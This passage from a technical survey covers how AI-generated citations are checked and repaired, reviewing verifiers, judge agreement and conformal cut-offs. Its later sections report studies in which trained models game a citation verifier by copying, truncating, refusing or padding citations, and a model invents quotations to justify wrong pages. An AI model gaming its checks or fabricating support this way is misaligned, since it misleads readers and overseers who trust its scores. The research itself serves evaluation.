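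Scanned documents cause similar problems. Qian and colleagues checked citations against both page images and the text that software had extracted from them. With Gemini as the verifier, the system recognised 90.4% of correct citations from the images, but at most 72.6% from the text alone. The extracted text often lacked the table cell, stamp or handwriting that supported the claim.

Without a dated copy of the source, nobody can tell whether a claim was unsupported from the start or lost its support when the page changed. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes a strict version of this practice. Its author linked every quantitative claim in a set of criteria to a word-for-word quotation from a fixed version of the source, and software blocked publication if any claim lacked one. In the first draft, 5 of 15 claims failed, although the author had read the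 sources and had no deadline. The source contradicted one claim, and the other four were broader than the evidence.

### Support in more than one place

A checker can give the verifier the full text of a short page, but with a long document it usually has to find the relevant passages first. One common method uses an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The checker compares the claim's list with each passage's list and picks the passages whose lists are most similar.

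In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) used this method to check medical answers against clinical guidelines. They split the guidelines into 512-token passages, each overlapping the next by 100 tokens so that a sentence near a boundary would keep some of its context. For each claim, the verifier received the seven closest passages. Searching again for each claim worked better than reusing the passages the model had drawn on to write the answer.

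*DEEPSCIVERIFY* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks a scientific paper's abstract first. To save effort, it searches the full text only when the abstract leaves the verdict uncertain.

Searching by passage works badly when the support is split between two passages. Suppose the second paragraph of a page says that work on Harrow Bridge began in January 2023, and the ninth says that the bridge reopened after 14 months. Together they support the claim that it reopened in March 2024, but a verifier that reads one passage at a time won't find enough support in either. Giving it both passages at once solves the problem if the search finds both, but the search may miss the second paragraph because it doesn't mention the reopening.

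One passage is enough to show that a page supports a claim. A verdict of "silent", meaning that the page doesn't address the claim, is reliable only if the search missed nothing, so a careful checker has the verifier read the whole page before giving that verdict.

### From verdict to repair

| Verdict | Usual repair |
|---|---|
| Supported | Keep the claim and its citation |
| Partly supported | Narrow the claim to what the page states, or cite a second page for the rest |
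| Silent | Find a page that supports the claim; otherwise delete it, or keep it without the citation and flag it |
| Contradicted | Correct the claim to match the page, or compare more sources if the page may be wrong |
| Page unavailable | Look for an archived copy; otherwise keep the claim and flag it |

Developers differ on how readily a checker should delete text. *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system for writing fact-checking articles in which a model is instructed to rewrite an unsupported sentence or replace its citation, and to remove the sentence only if no available evidence supports any version of it. Qian and colleagues delete claims that the verifier rejects, but keep and flag those it neither confirms nor rejects. The editing rules in *CiteEval* (2025) mark a fact found in no source with citation number 0 to show that it came from the model.

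A checker that assigns a claim to a new source has to fetch and check that source too, or it may replace one bad link with another. Finding the right source is also hard for people. *CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system picked the same scientific paper as the human author of a passage 68.1% of the time, compared with 69.2% for people. Both probably found a suitable paper more often than that, since more than one paper can support the same sentence.

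### Entailment classifiers and language models as judges

An entailment classifier takes a passage and a claim, and estimates whether the claim follows from the passage. The usual version returns three probabilities. For the passage about Harrow Bridge and the claim that Dana Cole led the repairs, it might return:

| Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.03 |

These invented numbers correspond to a verdict of "silent". Some classifiers return only the probability of support, and the user chooses a cut-off, often 0.5. These classifiers can't distinguish a source that doesn't address the claim from one that contradicts it. Classifiers are fast and take little computing power, but they give verdicts without explanations, and many accept only short texts, so they depend on the passage search.

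A language model acting as a judge receives written instructions, the claim and the page, often with a few worked examples. It writes its verdict as text and can add a reason and a quotation. Xu and colleagues asked their judge for a verdict, the pages it relied on, the supporting passage and a confidence score. A quotation is useful because ordinary software can search the page for it and reject the verdict if the words aren't there.

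Judges can read long pages and combine distant passages, but they cost more to run. They can also approve a claim based on their training data, even when the page doesn't mention it. Their instructions usually forbid this, but a model may not follow them. Both kinds of verifier make enough mistakes that their error rates need measuring before anyone relies on them.

The distinction is now less sharp. *ThinknCheck* (2026) describes small models that take a document and a claim, write a few lines of reasoning, and answer "YES" or "NO".

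### FActScore, SAFE, MiniCheck and their successors

The earlier systems FActScore and SAFE shaped current checkers. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits a model's biographies into small facts and calculates the share that Wikipedia supports. SAFE, from 2024, adds a separate rewriting step and uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia. It sends up to five queries for each claim and reads the top three results for each query.

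Neither system was designed to check citations. If a model cites the wrong page for a true statement, both will count the statement as supported as long as they find support elsewhere.

MiniCheck, also from 2024, is closer to citation checking because it checks one claim against one document. Tang, Laban and Durrett trained this small model on artificial examples of supported and unsupported claims, and it matched GPT-4 on their benchmark. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared it with GPT-4o on about 3,000 claims from biographies. MiniCheck agreed with the human labels 83.1% of the time, and GPT-4o, which costs much more to use, agreed 84.3% of the time.

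Researchers have since improved different parts of this process. VeriScore and Claimify focus on extracting claims. *InFi-Check* trains a verifier on claims linked to the exact sentences that support them, so that it can also name the type of error. *FISCAL* (2025) retrained a larger version of MiniCheck for finance. The model's F1 score rose from 67 to 86 on FISCAL's own test data, but only by about 8 and 11 points on two other financial datasets, which suggests that much of the gain came from matching the style of the training data.

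In 2026, several companies released "decision models", which answer a closed question with a probability instead of text. According to Hobbs and Hinson, five of them held the top places in November on LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark of 29,320 claims with human labels. The five were Nimble, Clef, Decider, Jev and d1-ultra.

Hobbs and Hinson's own checker, sold by a company they founded, runs two decision models on every claim. It adds a slower general-purpose model unless both are confident that the document supports the claim. The checker counts evidence against a claim only if two models agree. It scored about the same as the best single model, so its main practical benefit may be its record of which model flagged which part of a claim.

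### A cheap check for names, dates and numbers

Ordinary software can catch many invented details without a verifier and with very little computation. It extracts every name, date and number from the answer, converts each to a standard form, and searches the page for it. For the bridge sentence, it finds "Harrow Bridge" and "14 months" on the page, but not "March 2024" or "Dana Cole", the two unsupported details.

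Most of the work is in the conversion, which has to be done for the page as well as the answer.

| Written form | Difficulty | What to search for |
|---|---|---|
| 3/4/24 | 3 April in Britain, 4 March in the United States | Both dates, unless other dates on the page settle the order |
| last March | Depends on when the page was published | March 2023 for a page from February 2024; probably March 2024 for one from June 2024 |
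| fourteen months | Written as a word | 14 months |
| £1.2m | Abbreviated | 1,200,000 pounds |
| Ms Cole | No first name | The surname, with a warning if the page mentions two people called Cole |

Checking only that a claim's details appear on the cited page misses cases where the claim attaches a detail to the wrong thing. Suppose a page says, "The Harrow tunnel opened in March 2024. The bridge followed in May." A summary that says the bridge opened in March 2024 will pass, because that date is on the page. Requiring the date and the bridge to appear in the same sentence would catch this error, but it would also reject correct claims when a page gives the date one sentence later.

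Overstatements and wrong citations can also pass a search for specifics. To test its auditors, *ScientistCrew* (2026) planted errors in a paper by pointing citations at the wrong source and widening claims beyond their evidence. It changed no numbers, so such a search would have found nothing wrong. Language models checking the same text flagged every planted error in all three runs, with two false alarms on the untouched claims. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well the models would do in ordinary use.

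The check also raises false alarms, because a page can support a detail without stating it. For example, George Harrison's age when his album came out can be worked out from his birth date and the release date, but a search for "25" on the page might find nothing.

Hobbs and Hinson's checker has a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source. The rule wrongly rejected 107 supported claims and caught 29 unsupported ones. The benchmark contains far more supported claims, so rates are a fairer comparison than counts. The rule rejected 0.47% of all supported claims and 0.45% of all unsupported ones, which is no better than rejecting claims at random.

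That result probably understates what the check can do by itself, because it ran after the models had given their verdicts and caught the easier errors. Even so, a missing number is better treated as a reason to look more closely than as proof of an error. The search is most useful for names, which a reader can rarely work out from other facts on the page.

### How much does repair help?

RARR was an influential early repair system, published in 2023 by Luyu Gao and colleagues. It writes questions about a text, searches the web for answers, and edits the text where the evidence disagrees, while trying to leave the rest unchanged. It was designed to correct text and find sources for it, so it doesn't test whether an existing link is on the right sentence.

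Qian and colleagues compared their system with an adapted version of RARR and with CiteFix, a 2025 method that moves citations to better-matching sources. The test used 928 citations to pages in scanned documents. The researchers had planted all the errors, and 34.3% of the citations were correct at the start.

| System | Correct citations after repair | Originally correct claims kept |
|---|---|---|
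| AtomCite, with three different models | 87.0–89.9% | 91.8–92.5% |
| CiteFix, rebuilt by Qian and colleagues | 50.3% | 100% |
| RARR, adapted by Qian and colleagues | 36.8% | 94.0% |

CiteFix could move a citation but not delete an invented claim. RARR could edit a claim but rarely acted when a correct claim cited the wrong page, which was the most common error in the test. A repair system needs to fix both citations and claims. The original versions of CiteFix and RARR might have performed better on the kind of text they were designed for.

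AtomCite discards more supported claims than the table suggests, because the last column covers only the 318 claims that had correct citations from the start. Another 362 claims were supported by the document but cited the wrong page. AtomCite looked for the right page only within two pages of the cited one, and for about 31% of these claims, or roughly 110, the right page was further away. Its rule is to delete such claims. Including the 25 or so correctly cited claims that it also lost, AtomCite discarded about a fifth of the claims the documents supported. A wider search would save some of them, but Qian and colleagues found that it also made the choice of page less accurate.

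The trade-off also changes when most citations are already good. Suppose an answer has 100 claims and its sources support 89 of them, as in the audit of AI Overviews. If AtomCite's rates carried over, it would act on about 10 of the 11 unsupported claims, leaving nearly all the remaining citations correct, but it would also lose about 7 of the 89 supported claims. Flagging the doubtful claims for a person to check would avoid most of that loss.

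AtomCite acted on 97–99% of the errors that models had made naturally, and it kept 88–95% of the claims that human annotators had confirmed. When it moved a citation, the new page was correct only 51–59% of the time.

Vladika and colleagues tested rewriting false claims instead of deleting them. Their system split medical answers into claims, checked each against guidelines, rewrote the false ones up to three times, and then rewrote the whole answer. People with medical training compared the original answers with the rewritten ones.

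| Questions | Number | Answer improved | Answer got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, used to develop the system | 50 | 20% | 8% |
| Prostate and breast cancer | 60 | 10% | 0% |
| Real hospital cancer cases | 40 | 50% | 7.5% |
| Neurology | 65 | 7.7% | 3% |

The remaining answers stayed about the same, often because the checker found nothing to correct. The checker helped most in the hospital cases, where the initial answers had more errors, but that result rests on 40 cases and one main evaluator. When the checker correctly identified a false claim, the rewrite improved it at least 92% of the time. In the hospital cases, though, 17% of the true claims it wrongly flagged became false after rewriting. The experiment measured the quality of the answers, not whether their citations supported them.

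A model also needs information it can use to revise a claim. In *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), a Qwen model made 33 unsupported claims in 512 final answers. It corrected all 33 when it received evidence against them and none when the check returned no information. A page that doesn't mention "Dana Cole" may be closer to the second case, since nothing on it conflicts with the name. If so, just showing a model the page and asking it to revise may leave the most common kind of unsupported claim in place. Telling the model that the page doesn't mention Cole, or deleting the claim by a fixed rule, should work better, but the experiment tested neither.

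Some citation repairs improve only an article's score. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes software that tidies the citations in generated articles. If an article names a source file without citing it, the software adds the file to the citations so that it counts towards the score, but does not connect it to any particular claim. The paper states that this step does not check whether the evidence supports the sentence. A before-and-after comparison is therefore informative only if someone rereads the cited pages after the repair.

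## How far can the checkers be trusted?

Verifiers make mistakes, and different verifiers make different ones. A measured failure rate therefore depends on the verifier as well as on the citations.

### Five verifiers, one set of citations

Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, had five automatic verifiers judge the same answers to research questions. Four open models wrote the answers, either with the prompts of two research agents, OpenScholar and PaperQA2, or without an agent. The measured share of unsupported citations ranged from about 3% with the most lenient verifier to about 18% with the strictest. Differences between the answers account for a few percentage points of that range, because the 3% is for models working without an agent, which had lower rates under every verifier.

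A cleaner comparison uses 300 citations that three of the verifiers all judged. Based on the reported rates, AttrScore, a small model trained to check attribution, flagged 13 of them (4%). GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, flagged 20 (7%), and DeBERTa, an entailment classifier, flagged 53 (18%).

| Pair | Flags from each | Flagged by both | Agreement on flags | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
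| AttrScore and GPT-4o | 13 and 20 | 5 | 0.30 | 92% |
| AttrScore and DeBERTa | 13 and 53 | 9 | 0.27 | 84% |
| GPT-4o and DeBERTa | 20 and 53 | 11 | 0.30 | 83% |

Overall agreement looks high because all three verifiers accept most citations, and two verifiers that accept nearly everything will nearly always agree. Goo and colleagues therefore measured agreement on flags separately:

agreement on flags = 2 × flagged by both / (flags from A + flags from B)

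For AttrScore and GPT-4o, this is 2 × 5 / (13 + 20) = 0.30. For accepted citations, the same calculation gives 0.90–0.96 across the three pairs.

A more common measure, Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement expected by chance. AttrScore accepted 95.7% of the citations and GPT-4o 93.3%, so random verdicts at those rates would agree 89.6% of the time:

expected = 0.957 × 0.933 + 0.043 × 0.067 = 0.896

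kappa = (0.923 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896) = 0.26

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It can be low just because one verdict is rare, so Goo and colleagues preferred the measure based on flags.

That measure is also limited by how many citations each verifier flags. DeBERTa flagged so many more than AttrScore that their agreement could not have exceeded 0.39, even if DeBERTa had flagged all 13 citations that AttrScore did. It flagged 9 of them, so these two verifiers differ mostly in strictness. AttrScore and GPT-4o often flag different citations, since their agreement was only 0.30 out of a possible 0.79. But the counts are small, and the 95% confidence interval for this pair runs from 0.08 to 0.50.

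A verifier that processes only the beginning of a passage will miss any support further down. Goo and colleagues warn that this shortcut inflates the share of citations judged unsupported severalfold. To avoid it, they ran AttrScore and DeBERTa on each passage in 600-character windows, moving 300 characters at a time, and accepted a citation if any window supported the claim. They gave GPT-4o the whole passage at once. The window method can still miss support split between distant sentences, and each extra window adds another chance of accepting a bad citation.

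### What is a flag worth?

Goo and colleagues measured the verifiers' error rates on 208 claim-passage pairs from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims with human labels.

| Verifier | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's own checker | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa | 25% | 97% |

GPT-4o catches far more unsupported claims than AttrScore, but most claims in an ordinary answer are supported, so it also raises many false alarms. Suppose 110 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, about the rate in the spring audit of AI Overviews. GPT-4o would flag 101 of them (0.92 × 110), along with 481 supported claims (0.54 × 890).

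| | GPT-4o | AttrScore |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims flagged | 101 | 59 |
| Supported claims flagged | 481 | 89 |
| Total flags | 582 | 148 |
| Share of flags that are right | 17% | 40% |
| Unsupported claims missed | 9 | 51 |

A person reviewing the claims GPT-4o flagged would read 434 more claims than one reviewing AttrScore's flags, and would find 42 more errors, about one for every ten extra claims. Checking 434 random claims from those AttrScore accepted would find about 26. The extra work may be worthwhile for medical advice, where a missed error can be dangerous. But if software deleted every flagged claim without review, GPT-4o would remove more than half of the supported claims, while AttrScore would remove a tenth.

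Much of the difference between these verifiers comes from the cut-off score each uses to call a claim supported. Goo and colleagues compared how often each verifier scored a random supported claim above a random unsupported one. The rates were 88% for AttrScore, 87% for GPT-4o and 90% for DeBERTa, close enough that none was clearly better. Changing AttrScore's cut-off would make it about as strict as GPT-4o, with a similar rate of false alarms.

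The SciFact error rates don't apply to the research agents' answers. GPT-4o accepted 93% of the 300 citations in those answers, which would be impossible if it rejected 54% of supported claims there too. Correcting the 93% for the SciFact error rates with the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a support rate of more than 200%. The agents' citations were probably easier to judge than the SciFact pairs. Goo and colleagues attribute much of the rise from 3% to 18% to strict verifiers rejecting good citations, but that explanation relies partly on the SciFact rates. The true failure rate in the agents' answers is unknown.

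AttrScore is also a poor guide to whether a claim is true. On PubMedQA, where the task is to judge whether a study's conclusion is yes or no, its kappa with the correct answers was 0.02. Goo and colleagues expected this, because AttrScore checks whether a source supports a claim.

### A guarantee on missed errors

Goo and colleagues use conformal prediction, a statistical method that can set a verifier's cut-off so that the verifier catches a chosen share of unsupported citations. The verifier must score each citation, with higher scores meaning more support.

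1. Collect *n* citations that people have judged unsupported, and have the verifier score them.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose α, the share of unsupported citations that the verifier may miss.
4. Calculate k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
5. Take the k-th lowest score as the cut-off, and flag every new citation that scores at or below it.

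With 99 known unsupported citations and α = 0.1, k = ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90. The cut-off is the 90th lowest score.

This works because, if a new unsupported citation is of the same kind as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are put in order. The rule flags it if it lands in one of the lowest 90 places, which has a probability of 90%. Ties at the cut-off can only raise the catch rate, because the rule flags them.

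The proof doesn't assume that the verifier is accurate. Even a verifier that assigned random scores would catch 90% of unsupported citations, but only by flagging about 90% of all citations. The method therefore controls missed errors, while the number of false alarms depends on the verifier's accuracy.

The "+ 1" matters most when there are few examples. With 25, the formula gives k = 24, and the expected catch rate is 24/26, or 92%. In simulations by Goo and colleagues, the formula caught 92%, while taking the 90th percentile of the 25 scores caught 85%. With fewer than nine examples, k is larger than *n*, so the method can't guarantee a 90% catch rate without flagging everything.

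The 90% is an average over many possible sets of examples. With any one set of 99, the actual catch rate would usually be within about 6 percentage points of 90%.

### When the examples are too easy

The guarantee depends on the known unsupported citations resembling those the verifier will check later. Goo and colleagues made theirs from QASA, a set of questions about research papers, by pairing 1,375 answers with wrong passages from the same papers. With the cut-off set to catch 90% of unsupported citations, the method caught 90% of other pairs made the same way. At the same cut-off, it flagged only about 3% of citations in OpenScholar's answers and 6% in PaperQA2's.

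The wrong passages were easy to recognise, with an average score of 0.20. Goo and colleagues then applied the same cut-offs to the 71 unsupported pairs in SciFact, whose scores averaged 0.50.

| Target | Cut-off | Caught in QASA | Caught in SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.42 | 90% | 37% |
| 94% | 0.47 | 94% | 44% |
| 98% | 0.63 | 98% | 61% |

The failure is too large to result from the small sample, since the 95% confidence interval for the 37% runs from 26% to 48%. Raising the cut-off to 0.83 restored a 90% catch rate on the SciFact pairs but also flagged about 46% of the citations in the research agents' answers.

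The SciFact passages are on the right topic but contradict the claim. Goo and colleagues expect real errors to be easier to detect than these but harder than the QASA ones. The most common failure in the AI Overviews audit was a page on the right subject that never mentioned the claim, and neither set directly represents that kind of error.

Goo and colleagues recommend labelling about 200 flagged citations from the system being checked and using them to set a new cut-off. Using only flagged citations would undermine the guarantee, because the sample would leave out unsupported citations that the verifier accepted, which have high scores. The new cut-off would then be too low. A random sample of all the system's citations would avoid this, but at a failure rate of 11%, someone would have to label about 900 citations to find 99 unsupported ones.

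### Moving a flagged citation

When the verifier flags a citation, Goo and colleagues' system looks for a better source among the other passages the writing model received. It ranks them with BM25, a standard search formula that scores a passage by the words it shares with the claim and gives rare words more weight. The verifier then checks the top-ranked passage, and the system switches the citation to that passage only if it passes.

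In one answer, the claim "these attacks are used to identify sensitive information leakage" had a citation to a passage that said only that word embeddings are trained on potentially sensitive data. BM25 found another passage describing how an attack reveals information leaking from models, the verifier accepted it, and the system moved the citation there.

To test the ranking step, Goo and colleagues used QASA questions for which people had marked the supporting passage.

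| Ranking method | Right passage came first |
|---|---|
| Gemma-4 models | 74–76% |
| BM25 | 69% |
| AttrScore | 58% |
| Qwen3.6 models | 51–52% |
| Random choice | 3% |

BM25 did as well as the best Gemma model when the claim and the passage shared many words. In the quarter of cases with the least overlap, BM25 found the right passage about 30% of the time and Gemma 53%.

BM25 also can't distinguish passages that support a claim from passages that contradict it, because both use similar words. The final check is meant to catch contradictions, but AttrScore accepted 46% of the unsupported SciFact pairs, so some links could change from a source that doesn't address the claim to one that contradicts it.

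The QASA test may also overstate how useful re-attribution is in practice, because every question had a supporting passage to find. In the research agents' answers, most of the correctly flagged claims had no supporting passage available. The system left those sentences in place and marked them as unverified.

### The right case, the wrong page

The models that Verma tested on altered legal citations flagged 93–100% of unrelated cases but as few as 37% of wrong page numbers.

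A high catch rate often came with many false alarms. Verma also tried a stricter prompt, which told the models to look for quoted words on the cited page and not to accept a page just because it was on the right topic. The table shows how five of the configurations performed on court opinions.

| Model | Wrong pages caught | Valid citations flagged | Wrong pages caught, stricter prompt | Valid citations flagged, stricter prompt |
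|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 51.5% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 67.7% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 73.2% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% | 11.9% | 77.9% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 77.5% | 49.3% |

Verma concludes that the stricter prompt made the models more sceptical of all citations without making them more selective. This fits most of the results, but Claude Opus 4.6 seems to be an exception. Under the stricter prompt, it caught 15 percentage points more of the wrong pages and its false alarm rate rose by one point, a better ratio than before. The same happened with legal briefs. If the model had only become more suspicious, its additional flags should have been less reliable than its original ones.

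GPT-5 often invented reasons for accepting a wrong page. In one case, the sentence under review quoted a court as holding that "statements must be analyzed in context", but now cited a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supplied a supporting quotation that was not on the page. In about two-thirds of the errors it missed, it said the page expressly or explicitly stated something that the page did not.

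A text search would have caught many of these errors. When GPT-5 accepted a wrong page for a sentence containing a quotation, the quoted words were missing from the page 92% of the time.

Some apparent mistakes may have been correct verdicts, because a neighbouring page can support the same point. Three legal analysts, who did not see the expected answers, agreed with them 88% of the time for court opinions and 84% for briefs. They reviewed only 23 citations of each type, so these figures are rough.

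### Do people agree about support?

Researchers usually judge a verifier by comparing it with people, but people also disagree, especially about partial support.

The largest comparison between human and AI judgements comes from TREC, a series of search-system evaluations run by the US standards institute NIST. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, collected almost 11,000 human judgements of citations from 45 submitted sets of answers. Human judges compared each sentence with the first passage it cited and rated the support as full, partial or none, and GPT-4o did the same.

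When the human judges worked without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts, they agreed with GPT-4o 56% of the time. Random verdicts in the same proportions would have agreed about 34% of the time. GPT-4o chose "partial support" for 36% of the citations, compared with 25% for the judges. The judges chose "no support" almost twice as often as GPT-4o did.

On a separate set of topics, the judges saw GPT-4o's verdict first, and agreement rose to 72%. The verdict may have helped them notice support they would otherwise have missed, or they may have deferred to it. The different topics could also explain some of the increase.

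Thakur and colleagues had another person reassess 537 of the disagreements between GPT-4o and the original human judges. This person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original judge 31% of the time in cases where the original judges had not seen GPT-4o's verdicts. The original judges had sometimes overlooked a statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. They had also accepted claims that the passage did not contain, perhaps because they already knew about the topic. GPT-4o made other errors, such as treating police and security specialists as the same thing. One extra reader can't settle who was right overall, but human labels clearly contain errors, so a verifier that disagrees with them isn't always wrong.

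Checkers are more reliable for comparing whole systems than for judging single citations, because many individual disagreements cancel out in an average. When Thakur and colleagues ranked the submissions by average support score, GPT-4o and the human judges put roughly nine out of ten pairs of submissions in the same order.

Smaller studies also find that annotators disagree about the boundary between full and partial support. In *SimInter* (2026), three annotators judged whether evidence supported 105 claims about the preferences of a recommendation system's users. In 32% of the comparisons between two annotators, one chose "supported" and the other "partially supported". With the two categories merged, agreement between one pair of annotators was 93%, but kappa was only 0.20, again because nearly all the verdicts were positive.

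In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), two annotators chose among four verdicts for each of 100 claims and agreed on 91. One annotator chose "partial" 10 times and the other 3 times, while the scoring model initially chose it 40 times. If partial support counts as failure, the failure rate could therefore be much higher with that model as the checker than with either person.

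People can agree about partial support when they have little text to read. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) compared two annotators and a language model on 70 medical claims, each with a word-for-word quotation as its evidence. Each pair of judges agreed 89–91% of the time on whether support was full, partial or absent. Liu and colleagues had two people assign types of error to 15 scientific citations and also found substantial agreement, with a kappa of 0.76. Requiring the writer to supply a short quotation probably makes checking more consistent, though these studies differ in too many ways to prove it.

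Experts don't necessarily agree with a model more than other people do. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared experts' judgments with those of a language model that scores computer science reports. The experts and the model agreed 69% of the time on whether the cited sources fully supported a claim, and 75% of the time on whether an individual citation supported it. The model was usually more lenient.

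In another part of the study, experts compared pairs of reports on how well the citations supported the claims. The experts agreed with the model 63% of the time when the topic was near their field and 53% of the time when they had written the questions themselves. Hwang and colleagues suggest that deeper knowledge leads people to expect more evidence. The difference could also be due to chance, because one group had only 60 comparisons and the other had 75.

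### When one model judges another

A model may rate its own text too highly. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) calls this self-preference bias and cites several earlier studies of it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models can recognise their own output and tend to favour it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labels identifying a text as the judge's own or another model's can bias the verdict.

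Self-preference is hard to measure. If a model wrongly believes that a bridge opened in March, it may prefer an answer with that date because it agrees with the answer, no matter who wrote it. In most of this research, models also judge which answer is better, which leaves more room for taste than judging whether a page supports a claim.

Jeong's biomedical audit provides a small counterexample. GLM-5.1 rejected its own citations far more often than those of the other two models. The sample of its own citations was small, and they may have been even worse than its rejection rate suggests, but any bias towards its own work clearly did not prevent that higher rate.

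Using a model from another developer doesn't guarantee an independent opinion. Thakur and colleagues gave their 537 disputed citations to Llama 3.1, a model from Meta. It agreed with GPT-4o far more than with the human judges. Its kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the judgements people had made without help. Because the sample contained only disputes, agreeing with GPT-4o meant disagreeing with the person. Even so, the result suggests that the two models judge partial support in similar ways, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent readers.

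### Training a writer against a verifier

Developers can also use a verifier to train the model that writes the answers. The model writes several answers, the verifier scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model may then learn to get high scores in ways that don't help readers, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained models to maximise the share of sentences that a small verifier found supported by the retrieved passages. A sentence copied from a passage nearly always passes, so copying is an easy way to raise the score. If *ρ* is the share of copied sentences, and *s* is the share of sentences that pass, then:

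score = *s* for the model's own sentences + *ρ* × (*s* for copied sentences − *s* for the model's own sentences)

For example, suppose that 99% of copied sentences pass the check, as do 89% of the sentences the model writes itself. Raising the share of copied sentences from 40% to 70% increases the overall score from 93% to 96%, even though the model's own sentences are no more reliable.

The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B on a set of ambiguous factual questions. A sentence counts as "empty" if the question alone supports it, for example "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song.

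| | Before training | After training | With a penalty for changing too much | With a penalty for copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score | 87% | 99% | 92% | 92% |
| Copied text | 39% | 73% | 39% | 12% |
| Words per answer | 74 | 14 | 60 | 37 |
| Empty sentences | 22% | 18% | 29% | 67% |
| Refusals | 6% | 0% | 15% | 65% |
| Expected short answers given | 46% | 28% | 42% | 20% |

A score based only on the share of supported sentences does not reward informative answers. Training a model on this score almost maximised it, but the answers became so short that they contained far fewer of the expected facts. Penalising copying led the model to refuse most questions instead.

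A model can also fool a verifier by padding its explanation with unnecessary citations. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a setting where software could calculate the correct answer exactly. A 4-billion-parameter model explained why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request by citing features of the request. One verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so it didn't detect unnecessary ones.

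After training against that lenient verifier, the model's score from the verifier rose to 0.94, but its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. In one explanation, the model cited eight features when only three mattered. Training against an exact verifier instead raised the true score to an average of 0.87. The lenient verifier did harm in all ten repeat runs, but the amount varied and was within the margin of error in three of them.

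Those explanations cited features of a request rather than documents, but citations to web pages could have the same weakness. If a verifier accepts a claim whenever any of the cited pages supports it, a model can improve its chances of passing by adding links. Penalising irrelevant citations, as citation precision does, would remove some of that incentive.

A better verifier helps but may not be enough. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model on medical and science questions with two verifiers. The weaker one agreed with a reference panel on 76–82% of judgements and the stronger one on 92%. The panel's scores stopped improving partway through training with the weaker verifier but kept rising with the stronger one. But in the experiment by Pham and colleagues, the verifier was often right to accept the copied sentences, and the problem was that the score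 itself rewarded the wrong thing.

Pham and colleagues changed the score so that a sentence earned credit only if it was in the model's own words, added something to the question, and was supported by the passages. They also rewarded each sentence separately rather than the answer as a whole. Across four models and five sets of questions, the typical share of the models' own sentences that were unsupported fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. They measured both with verifiers they had not used in training. Human annotators also checked answers from one of the models and found 24.8% of its sentences unsupported, down from 33.2% before training.

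## Can a system be built to cite only what it has read?

Developers can build a system in which every citation points to a real passage in the documents the model received, but they can't yet ensure that the passage supports everything in the sentence beside the citation. The errors that remain depend partly on whether the system chooses its sources before, during or after writing.

### Three orders of work

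The fastest method is for the model to write the text and its citations together, adding numbered markers that software turns into links. The software can reject any number that isn't on its list of fetched documents. This prevents citations to made-up documents, but the model can still write "led by Dana Cole [1]" when document 1 doesn't say so.

A system can also write the answer first, then split it into sentences, search for the passage closest to each one and attach a link. This leaves fewer sentences without a citation and works on text that already exists. But the closest passage may not state the claim, so a sentence about Dana Cole could still get a link to the Harrow Bridge page. The answer may also come entirely from the model's memory.

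*MegaMem* (2026) describes a system that limits this risk by giving the model only a small set of passages to write from. Once the answer is final, a separate step keeps only the documents that directly support it. This step reduced the average number of reported documents from 5.00 to 2.31. It didn't change the quality of the answers, because it only removes sources and can't edit the text.

Selecting passages first restricts the model most. *RAGSmith* (2025) outlines the process, which goes roughly like this:

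1. Pick out the phrases or sentences in the documents that bear on the question.
2. Plan the answer by grouping the passages that belong together.
3. Write one sentence from each group.
4. Cite the passages in that group.

The system selects a source passage before it writes the sentence, so it doesn't have to find a page to match something it has already written. According to *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), this also makes unsupported additions easier to locate, but the selected passage may leave out a qualifier. The model can still add details from its training. For example, given only the words "Harrow Bridge reopened after 14 months of repairs", it can add "in March 2024".

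Selecting first usually takes several calls to a model, which makes it slow. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure in LLMs*, left it out of their experiments for this reason.

### Citing while writing or afterwards

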